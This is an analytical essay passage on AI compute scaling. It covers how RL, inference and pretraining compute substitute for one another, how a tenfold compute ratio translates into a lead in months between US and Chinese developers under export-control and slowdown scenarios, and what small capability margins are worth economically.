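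Scaling up RL was a good investment while RL was a small part of the training cost. If o1's RL cost 1% as much as its pretraining, increasing it tenfold raised the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord expected only another jump or two from cheap RL. A year later the frontier had not slowed down. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026), or about 19 points a year (own calculation), though the index doesn't show how much of this gain came from longer reasoning.

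Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that scaling inference is often more efficient than scaling RL but doubts the figure of 10,000. Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on a company's graphs, and RL methods have probably improved since o1. In one comparison, a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of the method DeepSeek used. If the slope doubled, a tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth a tenfold increase in inference compute, and replacing a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more (own calculation from Ord's rates).

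The newer recipe comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how RL scales. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve. As RL compute C grows, the share of the total possible gain that the model has achieved is

1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the gain and B is the steepness of the curve. Curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, even in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

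The value of a tenfold compute ratio on such a curve depends on where both developers are on it. With B = 2, about the value for their recipe, a leader at 3.2 times C_mid has achieved 91% of the gain, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's RL compute has achieved 9%. If the leader is at 100 times C_mid, the follower has achieved 99% and the difference is negligible (own calculations).

The maximum success rate that RL can reach also differs between developers. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one test. Longer answers and larger models raised it too. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. More RL can't take the smaller model past its maximum, so beyond that point RL can't substitute for model size.

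Most training runs end long before that point. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits such runs about as well as the S-curve. Both can predict mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used for the fit, but they are less reliable for coding and planning. These results therefore don't justify extending an exchange rate measured over a hundredfold range of compute by another hundredfold.

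### Laws that combine two kinds of compute

Two studies from 2026 model the trade-offs directly. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they found

success = *f*(pretraining loss) + *s* × log₁₀(RL compute / reference amount).

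The first term means that better-pretrained models do better after the same amount of RL. The slope *s* also rises with the amount of pretraining data. A leader with a better base model therefore gains more from each tenfold increase in RL than a follower does, and the exchange rate differs between the two. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern.

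The best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as budgets grew. Even if a leader used 28% and a follower with a tenth of its compute used 20%, the leader would have 14 times the follower's RL compute and 9 times its pretraining compute (own calculation). So one ratio for the whole training run is a fair summary when both developers divide their training compute well, but it is misleading when one of them still spends very little on RL.

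Shen and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was right. RL greatly improved the first attempt but often did little for this second measure, which extra pretraining improved more. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened good moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. The gains from RL and repeated attempts therefore overlap, because RL partly works by making the model give first an answer it would otherwise have found after several tries. A follower can't add up the full gains from both.

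Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combined pretraining with repeated attempts. They extended the Chinchilla law to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/*n*^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and *n* the number of attempts. L measures failure to find the right answer in any attempt, and the other letters are constants. A model with fewer parameters costs less per attempt, so it can make more attempts on the same budget. With equal training and inference budgets, small models trained on unusually large amounts of text beat models of the size that Chinchilla recommends on all eight tasks. On simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 57.9% of the time with about 27 attempts, against 18.4% for a model with 901 million parameters and a single attempt (numbers of attempts: own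 calculation).

Extra attempts shrink only the last term of the formula, so they let a follower match the leader only if the follower's disadvantage in the two middle terms is smaller than the leader's last term (own derivation). If the leader also makes many attempts, its last term is already small and the follower can't catch up this way.

Both laws come from models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Roberts and colleagues also count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only if there is a way to identify the right answer. No law yet covers pretraining, RL and inference together for frontier models.

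### Where substitution stops

The table collects the rates. The figure for pretraining and RL is derived from other rates, and nobody has measured it directly.

| Amounts with equal effect | Evidence | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10× training, 15× search | Hex, 9 × 9 board (Jones) | searches of 1 to 512 positions, below perfect play |
| 10× training, 10× to 100× inference | several techniques (Villalobos and Atkinson) | about 10× saved per technique, 100× to 1,000× combined |
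| 10× training, 14× tokens | GPQA Diamond (Ruiloba Portilla; ratio: own calculation) | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP of training |
| 10× RL, 3× inference | AIME, o1 and o3 (Ord) | up to 10,000× RL or 100× inference |
| 100× pretraining, 50,000× to 1,000,000× RL | derived from the rates of Jones and Ord | untested |

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* interprets the older evidence as showing, consistent with the second row, that increasing inference compute tenfold often has as much effect as increasing pretraining compute 3- to 10-fold. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* adds that one can be traded for the other only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

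Ruiloba Portilla found that scores for reasoning models released in each half-year levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models could usually benefit from more tokens before levelling off, but models with more training compute still scored higher at every token budget. A follower can therefore close part of the gap with the leader by using more tokens, until its own model stops improving.

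Long tasks can make inference look more powerful than it is. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* points out that a bigger job takes more tokens for the same reason it takes a person more hours. Only the extra tokens a weaker model needs for the same job substitute for training. Up to a certain task length, a model's token use grows roughly in step with human working time. Beyond that length, the model needs more and more tokens for each further gain. More capable models reach this point at longer task lengths.

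### A follower with a tenth of the training compute

Consider a leader and a follower with shared methods and a training compute ratio of 10. With *g* = 5 and *a* = 3, the lead is 10.2 months. The follower now spends *x* times as much inference compute on each task as the leader. If tenfold training is worth *m*-fold inference, the lead becomes

*T* = (ln *R* − ln *x* / log₁₀ *m*) / ln(*g* × *a*).

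With *x* = 5 and the Hex rate of *m* = 15, this is

*T* = (2.303 − 1.609 / 1.176) / 2.708 = 0.34 years, or 4.1 months.

The table compares this rate with AlphaCode's and with the upper end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range. The last column assumes that the follower also has a tenth of the leader's compute for serving users (own calculations).

| Follower's inference compute per task | Lead, *m* = 15 | Lead, *m* = 32 | Lead, *m* = 100 | Tasks it can serve |
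|---|---|---|---|---|
| same as the leader's | 10.2 months | 10.2 months | 10.2 months | 1/10 of the leader's |
| 3 times | 6.1 months | 7.0 months | 7.8 months | 1/30 |
| 5 times | 4.1 months | 5.4 months | 6.6 months | 1/50 |
| 15 times | none | 2.2 months | 4.2 months | 1/150 |

The first few multiples of inference compute reduce the lead the most. Tripling inference compute removes two to four months of the lead. Going from five to fifteen times removes about the same amount again, but cuts the number of tasks to a third.

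According to the GPQA figures, the follower has to generate 14 times as many tokens for full recovery, but it may need less compute for each one. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so the follower uses only 4.5 times the leader's compute per task. If the two models are the same size, it uses 14 times as much. The gpt-oss models are between these cases, since the larger one had nine times the training compute but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that size difference, the follower needs about 10 times the leader's compute per task (own calculations). These figures leave out the additional memory that very long reasoning takes up.

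A follower that has a tenth of the leader's chips and needs 4.5 to 14 times as much compute per task can serve only 1/45 to 1/144 as many tasks at the leader's level. If memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, the gap between the top American and Chinese developers is 6.2-fold instead of tenfold, and the range becomes 1/28 to 1/89 (own calculations). The follower loses less capacity on everyday questions, which its model can answer without extra reasoning. Extra inference is most practical for a few valuable tasks, such as a hacking operation or a research problem, and least practical for a service with many users.

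The cost penalty shrinks over time. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, for example, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, at about a third of the cost. At the estimated rate, a cost 4.5 to 14 times the leader's present level would fall to that level in 8 to 20 months (own calculation). Capacity to serve users is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. But the leader also benefits from this growth, and its best models will have improved by the time the cost has fallen that far.

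### Which ratio to use

The ratio between two developers' training runs, counting pretraining and RL together, is the right one for comparing the best performance they can achieve regardless of cost. If the follower lets its model reason for longer, the leader can do the same, which cancels the follower's gain until both models stop improving. The better-trained model usually stops at a higher level. In the example, the ratio is 10 and the lead is 10 months. The lead would look shorter than it is if only the follower used extra inference in the comparison.

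At equal cost per task, the ratio between training runs overstates the difference, because a follower's smaller model produces more tokens for the same money. If its model has a third of the leader's parameters, it gets about three times as many tokens, which is equivalent to 2.7 times as much training at the GPQA rate. The effective ratio is then 3.7 and the lead about 6 months. If the two models differ in size only as much as the gpt-oss models do, the ratio is 7.4 and the lead about 9 months (own calculations, *g* = 5, *a* = 3). The leader can recover some of the lost lead by training a small model of its own for longer, as the results of Roberts and colleagues suggest it should.

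A ratio of chip stocks helps show how many tasks each side can serve, but it doesn't answer either question. Published scores rarely make clear which comparison they represent, so readers also need to know what the test cost to run. Kimi K3, for instance, nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and was cheaper to run on it, so at least at those prices, Moonshot did not achieve its score through more expensive inference.

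## Forecasts to 2028 and beyond: what happens when compute growth slows or diverges

With shared progress, a tenfold compute ratio gives a lead of 8 to 10 months only while both sides multiply their training compute fivefold every year. Forecasts for the rest of the decade depart from that assumption. Anthropic expects Chinese compute to grow much more slowly than American compute if Washington cuts off China's access to foreign chips, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow for everyone. If the two growth rates diverge, both the capability gap and the lead in months grow, whereas a general slowdown lengthens the lead without changing the capability gap.

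### When one side grows faster

Let the leader's training compute grow by a factor of g_L each year and the follower's by g_F. After *t* years the compute ratio between their training runs has changed from *R* to

*R* × (g_L / g_F)^*t*.

How soon the follower reaches the leader's present level depends only on the follower's own pace. With shared algorithmic progress *a*, the forward-looking lead is

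*T* = ln *R* / ln(g_F × *a*).

The backward-looking lag depends on the leader's past pace instead. It is ln *R* / ln(g_L × *a*).

With *R* = 10, g_L = 5, g_F = 3 and *a* = 3, the follower needs 2.303 / 2.197 = 1.05 years, or about 13 months, to reach the leader's current level. The leader was at the follower's current level 2.303 / 2.708 = 0.85 years ago, or about 10 months ago. The table continues the example (own calculations).

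| Years from now | Compute ratio | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.2 months | 12.6 months |
| 1 | 17 | 12.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 2 | 28 | 14.7 months | 18.2 months |
| 3 | 46 | 17.0 months | 20.9 months |

Today's forward-looking lead is 12.6 months, which is also the lag an observer will measure when the follower reaches the leader's current level. Benchmark comparisons measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, so they show a divergence in compute late.

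The formula also applies when the follower's compute grows faster than the leader's. If the leader slowed to threefold growth a year while the follower kept growing fivefold, a tenfold advantage would disappear in ln 10 / ln(5/3) = 4.5 years (own calculation).

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of the competition with China. In the first, the American government stops chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and pulling further ahead. China matches the American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030, so the range describes a forward-looking lead. In the second, these channels stay open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic describes the lead in May 2026 as "at least several months" and doesn't explain how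 it arrived at the 12-to-24-month figure.

The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's output would therefore be 25 times Huawei's in 2026 and 50 times in 2027 (own calculation). These ratios compare only the two companies' output in a single year, so they omit the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and all the chips China already owns or imports. A second study, which Anthropic doesn't name, covers both countries' whole AI sectors and finds that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China under stricter controls.

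A ratio of 11 is only slightly above the present ratio of 10. With both sides growing fivefold and *a* = 3, it gives a lead of 10.6 months if progress is shared and 17.9 months if it is private. A lead of 12 to 24 months would require a ratio of 15 to 225 in the shared case, but only 5 to 25 in the private case (own calculations). Anthropic's reasoning is close to the private case. Anthropic argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find better methods.

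However, the private formula overstates the present gap, as it did with the earlier estimates. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the American lead in November 2026 at six to nine months, with roughly seven times the compute. For that ratio, the shared formula gives 7 to 9 months and the private formula gives more than 14 (own calculations, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and 3).

### Counting chips to the end of 2028

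Projecting each country's chips gives a stronger argument for Anthropic's range. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, which puts the country's total near 2 million H100-equivalents.

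China's future supply of AI chips depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, partly with foreign memory from a stockpile that will run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei could make about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output is forecast to rise from 23 million in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. Nvidia's chips are also improving faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

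If the United States had eight times China's compute at the end of 2025 and receives 72% of Nvidia's output (its share of the world's AI compute since 2022), it would have a total of about 139 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 and China about 5 million, a ratio of 27. American compute would have grown 2.1-fold a year and Chinese compute 1.4-fold (own calculations). These estimates also assume that output in 2027 falls between the figures for 2026 and 2028, and that other Chinese designers use the remaining domestic memory as well as Huawei does. They exclude any foreign chips that China obtained in 2026, which would lower the ratio, and Google's and Amazon's chips, which would raise it.

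The table converts all these ratios into forward-looking leads with shared progress (own calculations).

| Compute ratio | Yearly growth, US and China | Lead, *a* = 3 | Lead, *a* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both AI sectors, unnamed study) | 5 and 5 | 10.6 months | 8.5 months |
| 25 (Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 output) | 5 and 5 | 14.3 months | 11.4 months |
| 50 (Nvidia and Huawei, 2027 output) | 5 and 5 | 17.3 months | 13.8 months |
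| 27 (total chips, end of 2028) | 2.1 and 1.4 | 28 months | 19 months |

The chip count therefore supports a lead of a year and a half or more, provided that all three channels close. If distillation continued and let Chinese developers use a third of the compute they would otherwise need, the figures in the last row would fall by 6 to 9 months. The upper figures are probably too high in any case, because the shared formula has overestimated China's lag so far.

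Most of the longer lead comes from the difference in future growth. Removing every smuggled chip China already has would raise the compute ratio only 1.5-fold and add less than two months to the lead (own calculation, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

The second scenario is also easy to reproduce. IFP estimated a ratio below four for one year with B30A sales. If the total ratio settled at four, the lead would be 6 months with shared progress, and a threefold saving from distillation would cut it to just over one month (own calculations, *g* = 5, *a* = 3).

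American policy has moved towards the first scenario since May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to train their most advanced models mainly through remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Washington could already restrict such access but had not done so. The licensing rule of November 2026 covers part of it. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has also set its overseas cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more legislation is on the way, though they also calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

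### Replies to Anthropic

Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the policies it recommends. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a response in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticises the company for urging tougher measures instead of calling for dialogue.

The most detailed reply is ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding doesn't dispute the lead of 12 to 24 months but doubts that it would decide much. Anthropic expects a military to deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Ding has found that armies and economies took decades to adapt to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, but concedes that AI might spread faster if it speeds up its own development. Ding also points out that Amodei expected transformative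 AI in 2026 or 2027 in an earlier essay, whereas Anthropic's paper gives 2028.

Export controls may push China to build a chip industry that no later controls can restrict, which would raise g_F. This side effect matters more if the decisive period is ten or more years away. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chip industry will catch up. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, agree for this decade and expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and production until 2030.

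But Huawei could grow faster than Nvidia while staying behind it. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would mean its output grows 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year after 2028. If Nvidia's output kept growing 2.1-fold a year, the ratio of its yearly output to Huawei's would fall from about 100 in 2028 to between 24 and 36 in 2030 (own calculations). Anthropic's growing lead could then peak around the end of the decade.

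Ding also objects that the paper offers only two futures, American leadership or a world shaped by authoritarian AI, and leaves out the many in between. The paper assumes that a large lead makes AI development safer because a close race tempts developers to skip precautions. Ding isn't convinced that a large lead always has this effect, and warns that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

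### When both sides slow down

Now let both sides' training compute grow only twofold a year. The ratio stays at ten, but with *a* = 3 the lead becomes

*T* = ln 10 / ln(2 × 3) = 2.303 / 1.792 = 1.29 years, or 15.4 months,

compared with 10.2 months at fivefold growth. The follower still needs ten times more effective compute to reach the leader's present level, and now takes longer to get it.

The capability gap between the two developers stays at about 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index because their compute ratio hasn't changed. But the slowdown reduces the frontier's pace from 14 points a year to about 9, so the follower takes 15 months to match the leader's current model, five months longer than it would have without the slowdown (own calculations).

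Just after the slowdown, the measured, backward-looking lag is still 10.2 months, because the leader made its last ten months of progress during the fast period. The lag then rises by about 4 months a year until it reaches 15.4 months (own calculation).

This example assumes that methods keep improving threefold a year while compute growth slows. That may be too generous, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute.

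### A forecast for longer tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, turns this dependence into a forecast. Its first equation makes the time horizon Y a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the accumulated gain from better methods. Its second equation describes how A grows:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

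E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much it helps, and β > 0 makes further improvements harder as methods advance. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate for A proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can stay constant only if log A grows λ/β times as fast as log E. The three researchers estimate that A's growth settles close to this rate within months.

If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, then

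growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the slope of log time horizon against log training compute, which was 0.454 for the Llama and Qwen families. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that γ was constant. The time horizon's exponential growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving the rate for compute also halves the rate for the time horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7 (own calculation).

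The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and then slow. After 2030, it assumes that growth continues at the rate of the last projected year. In this forecast, tasks that take a person one month become feasible at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the past trend. At 80% reliability, they become feasible seven years later than the past trend suggests.

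The delay is longer for harder milestones because more doublings remain when the slowdown begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone four doublings away comes 28 months late and one eight doublings away comes 56 months late (own calculation). An 80% time horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, so it needs more doublings to reach the same task length.

Some evidence supports the assumption that γ is constant. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within the two model families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on more or less text than is optimal. But if the shallower slope of the largest models reflects diminishing returns, the delays are even longer, and models reach 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

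Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% when the model leaves researchers out.

Automated AI researchers could make a far greater difference, but the model excludes them by design. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better methods, so even a million automated researchers would not speed up progress without more chips. The model therefore leaves out any research feedback loop running on existing hardware, and the three researchers say their forecast holds only until such a loop starts.

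The same model implies longer leads after a slowdown than the simple shared formula. The table compares three cases for a tenfold ratio of training compute, after both sides settle at the new growth rate (own calculations). In the middle column, *a* is 3 at fivefold growth and falls to 2.1 and 1.6 as compute growth slows.

| Yearly compute growth, both sides | Shared progress, *a* stays at 3 | Shared progress, *a* slows with compute | Private progress |
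|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 10.2 months | 10.2 months | 17.2 months |
| 3-fold | 12.6 months | 14.9 months | 25.2 months |
| 2-fold | 15.4 months | 23.7 months | 39.9 months |

In each column the capability gap is the same in every row.

### Is compute growth slowing?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute growth would soon slow, because each further expansion takes longer to build. It estimates that more expensive projects take longer to go from planning to a deployed model.

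| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

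Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once, since overestimating the returns would be ruinous. They prefer to expand in steps and check the revenue from each before funding the next, so longer delays slow growth. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the delays would push this back to about 2035.

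Growth over those ten years would average about 1.5-fold a year. If one company had ten times the total compute of another, its lead with shared progress would rise from 14.6 to 18.2 months (own calculations, *a* = 3).

Epoch AI lists several reasons why the slowdown could be milder. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments can spend heavily to save time. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks, without waiting for each model's revenue. Epoch AI thinks the effect could plausibly be only half as large as its best guess, but it still expects a slowdown.

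The chip shortage of 2026 fits this argument. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), finds that chip production has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new AI compute. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Despite the surge in AI spending, TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. New factories take two to four years to build, so the lower investment is limiting supply now. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its most advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. The company has since run its 3-nanometre lines near or above their planned capacity, partly by postponing maintenance.

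Until recently, AI companies could get around such limits by outbidding phone and computer makers for existing capacity. That is becoming harder because AI already accounts for most demand for working memory. TSMC expects supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of memory maker SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

Despite the shortage, AI compute production is still growing fast, at over threefold a year according to CNAS. Projections for Nvidia rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, which implies growth of about 2.1-fold a year (own calculation). They cover only one company, but they suggest that supply will grow more slowly over the next two years than it does now.

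The shortage need not affect both countries equally. When uncertainty over export rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to newer chips for American customers. But Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese factories, so once China loses access to foreign chips, a bottleneck at TSMC slows only the American side.

Suppose China starts with a tenfold disadvantage in total chips and its compute grows 1.4-fold a year. If American compute grows threefold a year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 46 after two years. If the shortage holds American growth to 2.1-fold, the ratio is about 22. With slower American growth, the capability gap is about 16 points on the Epoch index instead of 20. The backward-looking lag is almost the same, at 20 months instead of 21, because the American frontier has also been moving more slowly (own calculations,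 shared progress, *a* = 3).

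## Altman's three observations: what a small capability margin is worth

A 12-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index does not measure how much more the leader's models are worth. In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Three Observations* that steady gains in capability bring explosive gains in value. A month earlier, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord had described the same gains as a poor return on compute. Both essays start from logarithmic returns, and their positions are closer than their tone suggests.

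### Two arguments from one curve

Altman's argument runs as follows.

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it.
2. The social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential".
3. Therefore exponentially growing investment has no reason to stop in the near future.

The essay's other observation is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Altman offers no evidence for the second premise. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that the companies paying for the compute receive enough of the value to cover its cost.

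Ord's argument has the same first premise.

1. Measures of AI quality rise with the logarithm of compute, or with a very small power of it.
2. A method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain is normally a sign of brute force.
3. Therefore scaling is an inefficient way to turn resources into quality, however fast quality improves over time.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Ord remarks that in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources. Better algorithms don't affect the argument, because they cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year without changing the shape of the curve. Ord's best-known figure is that halving a model's loss takes a million times more compute. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "probably it's game over" after two more halvings.

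The million-fold figure comes from the 2020 scaling law for total loss. Halving only the reducible loss takes about 90 times more compute under the Chinchilla law, so how poor the returns to compute look depends heavily on which loss one halves.

Ord does not conclude that developers are wasting their money. Forethought's essay concedes that financial returns may scale much better than technical measures do, perhaps even better than linearly, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. (A race for a single prize would explain it too, so heavy spending is weak evidence for Altman's second premise.)

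### Logarithmic capability and three kinds of value

Knowing that capability grows with the logarithm of compute doesn't settle what a small capability margin is worth, because the capability scale is partly a convention. In Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo points, so returns measured in Elo are logarithmic. But Elo is the logarithm of another measure, Bradley-Terry strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* explains this measure as a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength and one random draw picks the winner. Tenfold compute multiplies Bradley-Terry strength by about 18 (own calculation: 10^(500/400)). The same games therefore show sharply diminishing returns in Elo and increasing returns in Bradley-Terry strength. Determining what a margin is worth requires a second function, from capability to value.

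Let capability *c* rise by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute. Three simple value functions are

bounded: V = V_max / (1 + 10^(c₀ − *c*))

linear: V = A × *c*

exponential: V = A × 10^(θ*c*)

In the bounded case, c₀ is the capability at which a model delivers half the maximum value. In the exponential case, value grows as compute to the power θ, so if θ = 1, ten times the compute brings ten times the value. In Altman's super-exponential case, θ keeps rising with capability. If it rises without limit, it must eventually pass 1, but that could happen next year or long after funding has run out.

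The table gives the value of the leader's model as a multiple of the follower's (own calculations).

| Value function | *R* = 3 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, follower at 1% of the maximum | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Bounded, follower at 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounded, follower at 99% | 1.007 | 1.009 |
| Linear, follower 10 units above a worthless model | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.454 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
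| Exponential, θ = 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Exponential, θ = 1.5 | 5.2 | 32 |

The first row is almost the same as the row for θ = 1. Early growth looks exponential even in a market that will eventually saturate, so we can't tell from fast growth today which function applies.

The row with θ = 0.454 applies if a model's value is proportional to the length of the tasks it can complete, and if time horizon rises with compute as it does within the Llama and Qwen families. Value then grows exponentially with capability but less than proportionally with compute, so the return is still poor in Ord's sense. For tenfold compute to yield tenfold value, value would have to rise faster than the square of task length (own calculation: 1 / 0.454 = 2.2). This is possible, since a model that can finish a month-long project may be worth more than one that can finish thirty day-long ones, but it is a strong assumption.

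Revenue growth gives a rough estimate of θ. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year, according to *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), while effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. If better models were the only cause of the revenue growth, θ would be about 0.6, and a tenfold compute ratio would be worth four times the revenue (own calculation: ln 5 / ln 15, with *g* = 5 and *a* = 3). New customers would have arrived even without better models, which pushes this estimate of θ too high, while falling prices push it too low.

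Even so, revenue has grown faster than compute spending, which has grown 3- to 4-fold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheaper hardware and better methods also add capability without larger budgets. Altman's conclusion can therefore hold for some years even if the second premise is false.

### What tenfold compute has been worth to workers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports one of two experiments that directly measured the economic value of more capable models. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. When the model had ten times the training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. The gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

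The second experiment covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali (2025) reports in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* that ten times as much compute cut the time per task by about 6%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). These results imply a θ of about 0.06 for translators and 0.03 for the other professionals (own calculations), far below the break-even value of 1.

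A θ of 0.03 can still be worth a lot of money, because a developer trains a model once and then sells it to everybody. Li and Bye use an estimate of about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If all of them worked 6% faster, that would equal adding about 6 million workers. At $40,000 each, the lowest salary Merali accepted in the second experiment, those workers would be worth $240 billion a year, while increasing a training run from $1 billion to $10 billion costs $9 billion (own calculation, excluding the cost of running the model).

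In Merali's figures, task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress, so the gain from tenfold compute is worth a lead of roughly nine months (own calculation from the regression coefficients). This is within the 8 to 10 months from the shared formula, but the match may be luck given the p-value, and the regression on compute does not account for release dates.

When the models worked alone, a tenfold increase in compute raised their average quality grade by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. They improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse. Users thus limited how much a better model could raise quality, whereas a company that let the model work alone would get the full improvement.

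These were tasks of 20 to 60 minutes in a chat window, and most of the models had no tools. The results are weak evidence about agents that work for a day, whose success depends much more steeply on error rates.

### Prices and real work in 2026

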